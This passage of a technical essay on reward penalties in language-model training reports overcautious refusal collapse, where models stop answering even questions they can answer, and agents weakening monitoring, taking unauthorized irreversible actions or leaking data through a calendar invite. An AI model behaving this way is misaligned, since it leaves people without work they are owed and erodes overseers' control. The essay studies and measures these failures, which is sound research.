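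PPO and GRPO also clip changes in probability. When an advantage is negative, the objective stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the model produced the rollout. This limit is the same whether the penalty is 5 or 500, and it matters when developers take several training steps on the same rollouts.

Adam, the most common adaptive optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square. It bases each step on the first average divided by the square root of the second. If a developer multiplies every reward by 50 throughout training, the numerator and denominator grow by about the same factor, so the steps hardly change.

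Adam preserves only part of the size of a rare large penalty. Suppose a parameter's gradient is usually about 1 in size, and the penalty for a deletion raises it to 50 for one step. With Adam's usual settings, the new squared gradient has a weight of 0.001, so the average square rises from 1 to about 3.5, and its square root, which divides the update, rises from 1 to 1.87. Over the following steps, the penalty moves the parameter about 27 times as far as an ordinary gradient would have, rather than 50 times. Ordinary updates drop to 53% of their usual size and take on the order of a thousand steps to recover.

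If the penalty is ten times larger, the deletion moves the parameter about 32 times as far, and ordinary updates drop to 6%.

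## Whether severe failures are sampled and recognized during training

Even an algorithm that keeps a penalty at full size can apply it only to rollouts where the failure occurs and the grader detects it. The worst failures are often rare, and some leave little evidence in what the grader checks.

### How often a rare failure appears

If a failure occurs in a fraction u of rollouts, a group of G rollouts contains at least one such failure with probability 1 − (1 − u)^G. Policy B deletes customer data in 1% of rollouts, so 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one deletion.

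| Failure rate | Groups of eight with the failure | Expected failures in 100,000 rollouts | Chance of at least one in 100,000 rollouts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 1 | 63% |

A failure that occurs on average once in 100,000 rollouts has a 37% chance of never appearing in a training run of 100,000 rollouts, though an agent in wide use might handle that many tasks in a day.

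Some serious misbehaviour is common enough to be sampled during training. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that in 1.9% of sessions in a public set of coding transcripts, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission. At that rate, about one in seven groups of eight sessions would contain a case. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, level 3 misbehaviour would appear in about one in 200 such groups.

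### Why a larger penalty doesn't make up for rarity

Suppose a failure subtracts 1,000 points from the reward and happens once in 10,000 rollouts. It lowers the average reward by only 0.1, but the standard deviation of the penalty across rollouts is 1,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 10. The standard error of the average penalty over n rollouts is about 10/√n, so getting it down to 0.01 takes about (10/0.01)², or a million, rollouts.

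With 10,000 rollouts, there is a 37% chance that the failure never occurs and the measured loss is 0, a 37% chance that it occurs once and the measured loss is correct, and a 26% chance that the measured loss is at least twice the true one. Raising the penalty tenfold, to 10,000 points, also multiplies the average loss and the standard deviation by ten, so the relative error stays the same. The training updates are likewise right on average, but most contain no information about the failure and a few contain a very large correction.

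Successful training makes the failure rarer still. In the simplest case, one parameter sets the log-odds of a deletion and the penalty is λ. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward then changes the deletion rate u at the speed

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\lambda\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

When u is small, 1/u grows at a steady rate of about λ. Cutting deletions from 1% to 0.1% takes about 900/λ units of training, and cutting them from 0.1% to 0.01% takes ten times as long. A real model may reduce deletions faster, because what it learns from one failure can generalize to similar ones.

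### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tackle this slowdown by training a second model to produce bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, defines a target distribution for each prompt:

$$\sigma(y) \;\propto\; p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

Here p is the main model, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. The target concentrates on bad outputs that the main model is still fairly likely to produce. The second model, q, learns to imitate it, and weights proportional to σ(y)/q(y) correct for the difference between the two. The main model's update is

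$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log p(y)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log p(y)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary REINFORCE with a baseline b. The second term makes the bad samples less likely, and α sets its strength. Zhao and colleagues first compared each bad sample's reward with the average for the bad samples. This made the less terrible ones more likely, so the model learned to produce them.

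The experiments compared RePULSe with four alternatives: PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with an extra penalty that grows exponentially as the reward falls, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad samples from the main model. Every method had the same total number of samples. RePULSe used half of its samples on a second model, so its main model got half as many updates.

In a toy test, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, few enough for the researchers to calculate the exact probability of an output from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and REINFORCE reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

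The larger tests used a model with 135 million parameters, which wrote up to 20 tokens, and one with 1 billion, which wrote up to 100. A learned reward model scored the outputs. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if it scored below −5 for the smaller model, where scores ran from about −7 to 7, or below −7 for the larger one, where they usually ran from about −10 to 10. On new prompts, RePULSe offered a better trade-off between achieving high average return and avoiding bad outputs. With the smaller model, the advantage appeared mainly where bad outputs were already rare.

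This is good evidence that deliberate sampling can suppress rare bad outputs, but only for short texts and small models. The advantage also depended on the main model having nearly finished learning. With weaker penalties for drifting from the original model, training took longer to converge, and the alternatives performed much better than deliberate sampling when given twice as many updates. If the original model almost never produces bad outputs, the second model may have too few examples of them to learn much.

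A graded reward helped with the search. RePULSe did worse when its target included every output below a cutoff, regardless of how far below it was. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because a continuous score always points the second model towards worse outputs, while a cutoff gives no signal if no sample falls below it. This argument for severity scales doesn't depend on the exact size of the penalties.

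### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

A developer can also measure how often a failure occurs before deciding whether to train against it. Measuring a rare failure directly takes many samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), researchers drew 1,048,576 samples to estimate that a model wrote a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000, which corresponds to about 13 toxic stories in the whole sample.

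Importance sampling needs fewer rollouts. It draws them from a substitute model that fails more often, then weights each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the substitute. The 1-in-10,000 failure that loses 1,000 points would occur in 10% of rollouts if the substitute made every version of it 1,000 times as likely. Each failure would then get a weight of 0.001 and count as a loss of 1 point. The average loss would still be 0.1, but the standard deviation would drop from 10 to 0.3, so 900 rollouts would give the accuracy that previously took a million.

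Real substitutes are less uniform. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made models less safe by altering their internal activations. With this method, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Their work also shows that a small test can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response to each. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobia also raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

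Angell and colleagues used examples of harmful outputs to build their substitute models, but a developer may have no examples of very rare failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid the need for examples by adjusting a model's weights to raise a smooth score related to the failure. In their simplest tests, which checked whether particular tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from a small model, 95% of estimates were off by a factor of about 16 or less.

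Severity scores can also make rare failures easier to sample. *SCARCE* (2026) describes subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a rollout might reach a 1-in-100,000 disaster through five steps in severity, each with a one-in-ten chance. Estimating the rate this way takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach, with as few as 200 evaluations, to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consume excessive resources. They generated the prompts artificially, so the estimates don't give the rate in ordinary use.

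### What the grader can see

A model learns nothing about the severity of a sampled failure if the grader misses it. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of a database with a correct version in each of 507 business tasks, so it catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. But 30 of the tasks needed a separate check of the agent's reply, because disclosing a confidential fact leaves the database unchanged. An agent could likewise email a customer list to a stranger and then complete its task perfectly. Checking each action as it happens can catch this. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) records every successful change an agent makes and whether the change reaches someone outside the organization.

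A check written in advance can also miss harm done by other means. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested agents that read emails containing an attacker's instructions. Removing the email-sending tool cut the attacks' measured success rate from 40% to 0%. But in one run the agent passed information to the attacker through a calendar invitation, which the benchmark's check did not cover.

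A model that inspects the environment can find such routes. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a judge that read only the agent's log changed its verdicts when the task was framed differently, while one that examined the environment's state was more consistent. Developers can turn each route the model finds into an automatic check that takes little compute.

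Sometimes the environment never produces the harm. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding that frontier agents repeated a change to outside data in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. A sandbox can't produce this failure if every command finishes immediately and every request arrives only once. Some test systems replace real tools with a language model that invents their outputs, so a query to a deleted table might still return its rows.

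The consequences of a failure may also come later. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether agents damage correct work after being falsely accused of an error. The environment replays a fixed set of later events on the final state, and the harm score is the share of those events that fail. This measures damage more directly than asking a judge how serious a change looks.

### Whether model judges agree on severity

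Many harms have no such test, so developers ask a language model to grade them. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model judges and three human annotators rated 80 examples on a scale of 1 to 5. A model judge and a human gave exactly the same rating 84.7% of the time for the tested model's reasoning and 86.7% for its final responses, at least as often as two humans did.

Agreement was lower in a small medical test. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared a clinician's severity grades for 20 medical facts with the consensus of two models. The grades matched on 14 facts and never differed by more than one level. But the clinician gave a lower grade to four of the seven facts that the models graded critical, the grade that would carry the largest penalty.

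Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high when most examples belong to one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting the agreement expected by chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's severity scores for counselling conversations, reduced to harmful or harmless, matched experts' verdicts 78–87% of the time, but kappa was 0.33–0.39. Human annotators also disagree with one another. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), their ratings of agents' behaviour from 0 to 5 reached 0.469 on a similar measure.

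Two other results suggest that judges have most trouble with the most severe and the borderline cases. Owiredu-Ashley had three frontier models grade 188 agent runs on a seven-level scale and compared their grades with those of a program that applied the same rules. The models matched the program 86–97% of the time, partly because half the runs were harmless. But they gave level 4 to every run that belonged at the top level, which is for a series of increasingly harmful actions. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), two judges agreed perfectly on clear cases (a kappa of 1.0) but hardly at all on a trained 8-billion-parameter model's borderline behaviour (0.08). The apparent benefit of training that model also depended heavily on the judge, as its harm score fell from 47.8 to 39.2 with one judge and from 42.6 to 41.4 with the other.

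### False alarms on the worst grade

Even when a judge has a low error rate, most of the severe failures it flags can be false alarms. Suppose an agent deletes customer data in 0.01% of rollouts, and the judge gives the worst grade to every deletion but also to 1% of the other rollouts. In a million rollouts, there are 100 real deletions and about 10,000 false alarms, so 99% of the worst grades are wrong. If the worst grade subtracts 50 points, the real deletions lower the average reward by 0.005 and the false alarms lower it by 0.5.

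If the false alarms are random, they don't change the direction of the average update, because the agent can do nothing to avoid them. But they raise the standard deviation of the penalty from 0.5 to 5, so it takes 100 times as many rollouts to measure the average penalty with the same precision.

False alarms do more damage when they depend on the agent's behaviour. Suppose they all come from legitimate repairs that rewrite the customer table. Such repairs make up 5% of rollouts, and the judge wrongly flags one in five. Each repair earns 1 point for passing but loses an average of 10 to false alarms, so training discourages these repairs.

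*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), for example, tested a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. When 2% of runs contained attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% did, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it confirms every real deletion and clears 99% of the false alarms, 100 real deletions and about 100 false alarms remain from the million rollouts. A program that counts the rows in the customer table could serve as the second check. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documentation, a flag from the company's monitoring system is a reason for review, and the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

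### What a new reward can and cannot restore

A developer who logs each rollout can recover the difference between policies A and B by regrading the rollouts on a severity scale. However, the grader may need more information than the conversation contains. Schmidgall and colleagues found that their psychiatric interviewer sometimes failed to ask the questions that would have revealed a hidden crisis. This omission leaves no harmful text to detect, but a grader that knows the simulated patient's full history can recognize it.

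A new reward can't distinguish A from B if the training environment never makes them behave differently. Suppose B deletes data only when it finds customer records more than a year old, and the training database contains none. A and B then behave identically in training, so any reward calculated from their rollouts has the same distribution for both. To distinguish them, the developer has to add old records to the database. If the records are there but the deletion is too rare to appear, the developer needs more rollouts or a way to sample the deletion deliberately.

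## Whether heavier penalties teach caution or inaction

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. In the database example, an agent that never attempts a repair scores 0, which is higher than the average for any agent that deletes data too often. A heavy penalty for deletions may therefore teach a model to check before it deletes, or to stop attempting repairs. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in question answering, where doing nothing means saying "I don't know".

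### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$$

which is above 0 only if

$$q>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 90% at λ = 9 and 98% at λ = 50. At λ = 0, which is the ordinary pass/fail reward, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If the reward for abstaining is *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (λ + *a*)/(1 + λ).

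This rule penalizes every error, while the grades for the database repair penalize only deletions, which leaves many more attempts worthwhile. An agent with a 10% chance of success should still attempt a repair under those grades if its risk of deleting data is below 0.2%. If the developer subtracted 50 points for every failure, the same agent should try only if it was 98% sure of success.

### Acting, asking and stopping

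Many agents can also ask a person before they act. Suppose asking lowers the reward by c and the reply shows whether the planned action is right. The agent then acts if the action is right and stops if it isn't.

| Choice | Average reward | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | q is below c |
| Ask | q − c | q is between c and 1 − c/λ |
| Act | q − λ(1 − q) | q is above 1 − c/λ |

With a failure penalty of λ = 9 and a deduction of c = 0.2 for asking, the agent should stop if its chance of success is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 97.8%, and act if it is higher. Without the option to ask, it should stop at anything below 90%. When the agent can ask, raising λ to 99 changes only the threshold for acting, which rises to 99.8%. A heavier penalty should therefore lead to more questions rather than more stopping, provided the deduction for asking is small and the replies are reliable.

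Real replies are less reliable. In an example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot's diagnosis of a fault is right with probability p. Acting on the diagnosis has an expected loss of 11 − 10p. Asking first has an expected loss of 6 − 1.5p, which allows for unhelpful and wrong replies, so the robot should ask if p is below 59%. The question itself accounts for 3 units of that loss. If it accounted for 6, the threshold would fall to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

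*PACT* (2026) builds this trade-off into a training reward for robots that work with people. Going ahead without asking earns 1 if no question was needed and −1 if one was. Asking earns 1 − c if the question was needed and −c if it wasn't, where c is the penalty for asking. Asking has the higher expected reward when the chance that a question is needed exceeds (1 + c)/3, or 40% at c = 0.2.

An assistant can do better by asking for clarification less often. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant that asked only when the expected benefit outweighed the drawbacks did around 6% better than one that always asked.

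Asking the user a single question may also do little to prevent harm if the agent then carries on as before. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied 1,036 decision points from simulated tool-use tasks. At each one, they tried every available type of action for one turn, then let the agent continue freely. The agent went on to take an unauthorized irreversible action in 4.3% of runs that began with a question to the user and 3.7% of runs that began with an irreversible action. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because only some decision points allowed an irreversible action.

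### Three reward levels in practice

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards for factual questions. The binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If one rollout abstains and another invents an answer, both get −1, so GRPO favors neither over the other. The three-level reward gives 0 for abstaining, so in a group of only those two rollouts, abstaining gets an advantage of +1 and the invented answer gets −1.

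With three levels, a group's mean reward is negative when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. GRPO then makes abstaining more likely, because abstaining scores above the mean. When correct answers outnumber wrong ones, GRPO makes abstaining less likely. This matches the 50% threshold for λ = 1. GRPO reinforces harmless failures in a group with a costly deletion for the same reason, but the effect is useful in the case of abstaining.

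The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a factual benchmark, with retrieved documents to consult.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-level reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Averaged across four benchmarks, the drop in accuracy was larger, from 52.2% to 44.4%, while wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

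The model abstained mainly where it should have. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Wei and colleagues also tested supervised training that taught the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had never got right. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%.

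### Tuning the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. They kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite-2B: correct | Granite-2B: abstained | Qwen-4B: correct | Qwen-4B: abstained |
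|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Each question had four possible answers, so even a random guess would be right 25% of the time. At −0.5, abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained.

The models differed in which answers they gave up. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, Granite's correct answers fell by 34 percentage points and its wrong ones by 45. About 43% of the answers it gave up would have been right, slightly below its overall accuracy of 49%, so it gave up answers almost regardless of whether they would have been right. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, Qwen's correct answers fell by 13 points and its wrong ones by 29. Only about 30% of the answers it gave up would have been right, compared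 with an overall accuracy of 61%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by about 10 points, but the contrast between the models is large.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. It had abstained in only 0.03% of its answers before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Supervised training on "I don't know" answers solved this problem but could make the model abstain too often. In one version, it abstained on 96% of problems when the reward for abstaining was 0.

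A small reward for abstaining can also stop a model from learning the task. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a reward for refusing, the agent reached 49.3% accuracy. With a reward of just 0.05, it refused 99.9% of questions, although answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. Refusing takes much less work than a multi-step search. An agent that has not yet learned to search may get more reward from refusing, and then it stops attempting the searches it would learn from.

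Starting from a model that had already learned from examples how to search prevented this collapse. With a fixed reward of 0.2, that model refused 23.9% of questions and got 48.8% right. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting a separate reward for each question, which was lower if an earlier version of the model had often answered it correctly. They lowered it, too, when the model refused too often. Accuracy rose to 52.9%, while the share of wrong answers barely changed (from 27.3% to 27.9%).

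### How training can collapse into abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how a model can stop answering even questions it would almost certainly get right. In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer, with probability s, and then writes the answer. Let v be the log-odds of answering and v₀ their starting value. For one question, the gradient with respect to v is

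$$s(1-s)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\bigr]$$

The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)q − λ, is the average gain from answering. The rest comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point with strength β. Both are multiplied by s(1 − s), so the reward gradient and the pull towards the starting model both shrink towards zero as the model stops answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

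This factor slows learning but does not choose its direction. If every question had its own separate v, the model would still learn to answer the questions worth answering. Che and colleagues show that collapse requires three conditions:

1. Answering every question scores worse on average than abstaining from every question.
2. The questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers, and the model's internal signal of confidence can shift that decision only by a limited amount.
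3. Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose λ = 1 and 80% of the questions are hard, with a 25% chance that the model answers correctly, while the rest are easy, with a 95% chance. Answering a hard question earns −0.5 on average and answering an easy one earns 0.9, so answering everything earns 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.22. The hard questions push the shared parameters towards abstaining more strongly than the easy ones push them towards answering. By the time the model could learn to tell the two kinds apart, it answers so rarely that it gets almost no signal.

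The KL penalty is too small to stop the model from learning never to answer. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, never answering adds a KL divergence of log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Even at β = 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues call typical, the penalty is 0.11, while the reward rises by 0.19 (from −0.19 to 0). The training curve therefore improves steadily as the model stops answering.

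GRPO adds a further problem once answers become so rare that a group contains at most one, alongside many abstentions. With only two reward levels in the group, the size of λ has no effect under GRPO, so a wrong answer counts exactly as much as a right one. The effective penalty is then 1 and the confidence threshold is 50%, even if the developer set λ = 9 to require 90%. A heavy penalty can therefore help push the model to abstain, then have no influence on which answers it starts giving again.

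Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model got 15–35% of attempts right on 80% of the training questions and at least 90% right on the others. Its first token determined whether it answered or refused. They used a method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalization could not be the cause.

On 500 new questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within 10 training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In matched runs without the reward signal from the hard questions but with the KL penalty, the median stayed at 1.000. By the end of the runs where the model stopped answering, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty's gradient was almost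 zero.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within 10 steps. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0, but the mean recovered only to 0.65. Collapse can therefore be temporary, though a developer might well stop training before the model recovers.

The first condition also fits Jha and colleagues' results. Granite's 49% accuracy was below the thresholds of 50% and 65%, where it abstained on most or all questions, and above the thresholds where it rarely abstained. But meeting the condition does not always cause collapse. Without retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 57.2% wrongly after binary training, so answering everything would have scored below 0. With three reward levels, it still answered 55% of the questions and got 38.7% right. Che and colleagues did not test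 free-form refusals like those in TruthRL, and they built their training sets to meet the first condition.

### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1-(Y-c)^2$$

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the developer has the system withhold any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants more caution can raise this threshold without retraining the model.

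The weight α has to be above 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence gets 1. A model could therefore increase its reward by getting worse at hard questions and reporting 0% confidence. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the first model averages 1.39 and the second still gets 1.

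In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69%. The share of reliably answerable questions that the system would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. One run with the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98%. A small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show whether a model can learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

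An agent could use the same approach by trying every repair in a sandbox and learning to predict the risk of deletion. The developer would then block risky commands on the live database. The agent keeps practising, but the method requires a sandbox where deletions happen for the same reasons as in real use.

### How large the penalty should be

Smaller penalties can also work better when the model has no explicit option to abstain. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models to solve mathematics problems with Python. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a response lost a fixed amount if all its code failed to run. Peak accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was 43.1% with a penalty of 0.1 and 37.9% without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, accuracy jumped to 41.4% and then dropped sharply.

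A model can avoid this penalty by writing no code, but the models in the main experiments used code in a growing share of their responses as training went on. Li and colleagues suggest that heavier penalties discourage experimentation. However, the run with the larger penalty started from a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's size. It also doesn't show that 0.1 is a good value elsewhere, because the right size depends on how large a penalty the task reward can offset.

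### Telling caution from withdrawal

A penalty tends to teach selective caution when the model can already tell risky cases from safe ones, acting still earns reward on average across the training tasks, and the agent can avoid what is penalized while finishing the job. Li and Shi's penalty on destructive commands met the last condition, and their model took more productive actions while doing less harm. Shen found that agents trained with a penalty for breaking rules still did all the real work on new tasks where the rules for valid evidence changed. A model is more likely to stop acting in general when the penalty falls on every failure, most training tasks are too hard, or inaction is the only way to avoid the penalty.

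The average reward cannot distinguish caution from inaction, because it rises in both cases. Accuracy on the questions a model answers can also mislead. When Jha and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0, Granite's accuracy on answered questions rose from 49% to 71%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 15% of all questions. Zhang and colleagues combine these two measures in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Granite's harmonic mean fell from 0.49 to 0.25, while Qwen's stayed at 0.61 even when the reward for abstaining reached 0.3.

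For the database agent, a developer should count deletions per attempted repair as well as per task. Suppose policy B starts refusing half of all tasks at random. Its deletions fall from 1% to 0.5% of tasks and its successes from 90% to 45%, but deletions remain at 1% of attempts. If it had instead learned to refuse the dangerous repairs, deletions per attempt would fall too.

The developer can also measure how often the agent attempts repairs on a disposable copy, where even a cautious agent should act because no valuable data can be lost. Another test is to put the agent in a sandbox and make it attempt the tasks it refused. If those attempts delete data no more often than its attempts at tasks it accepted, the agent is refusing work without regard to the risk.
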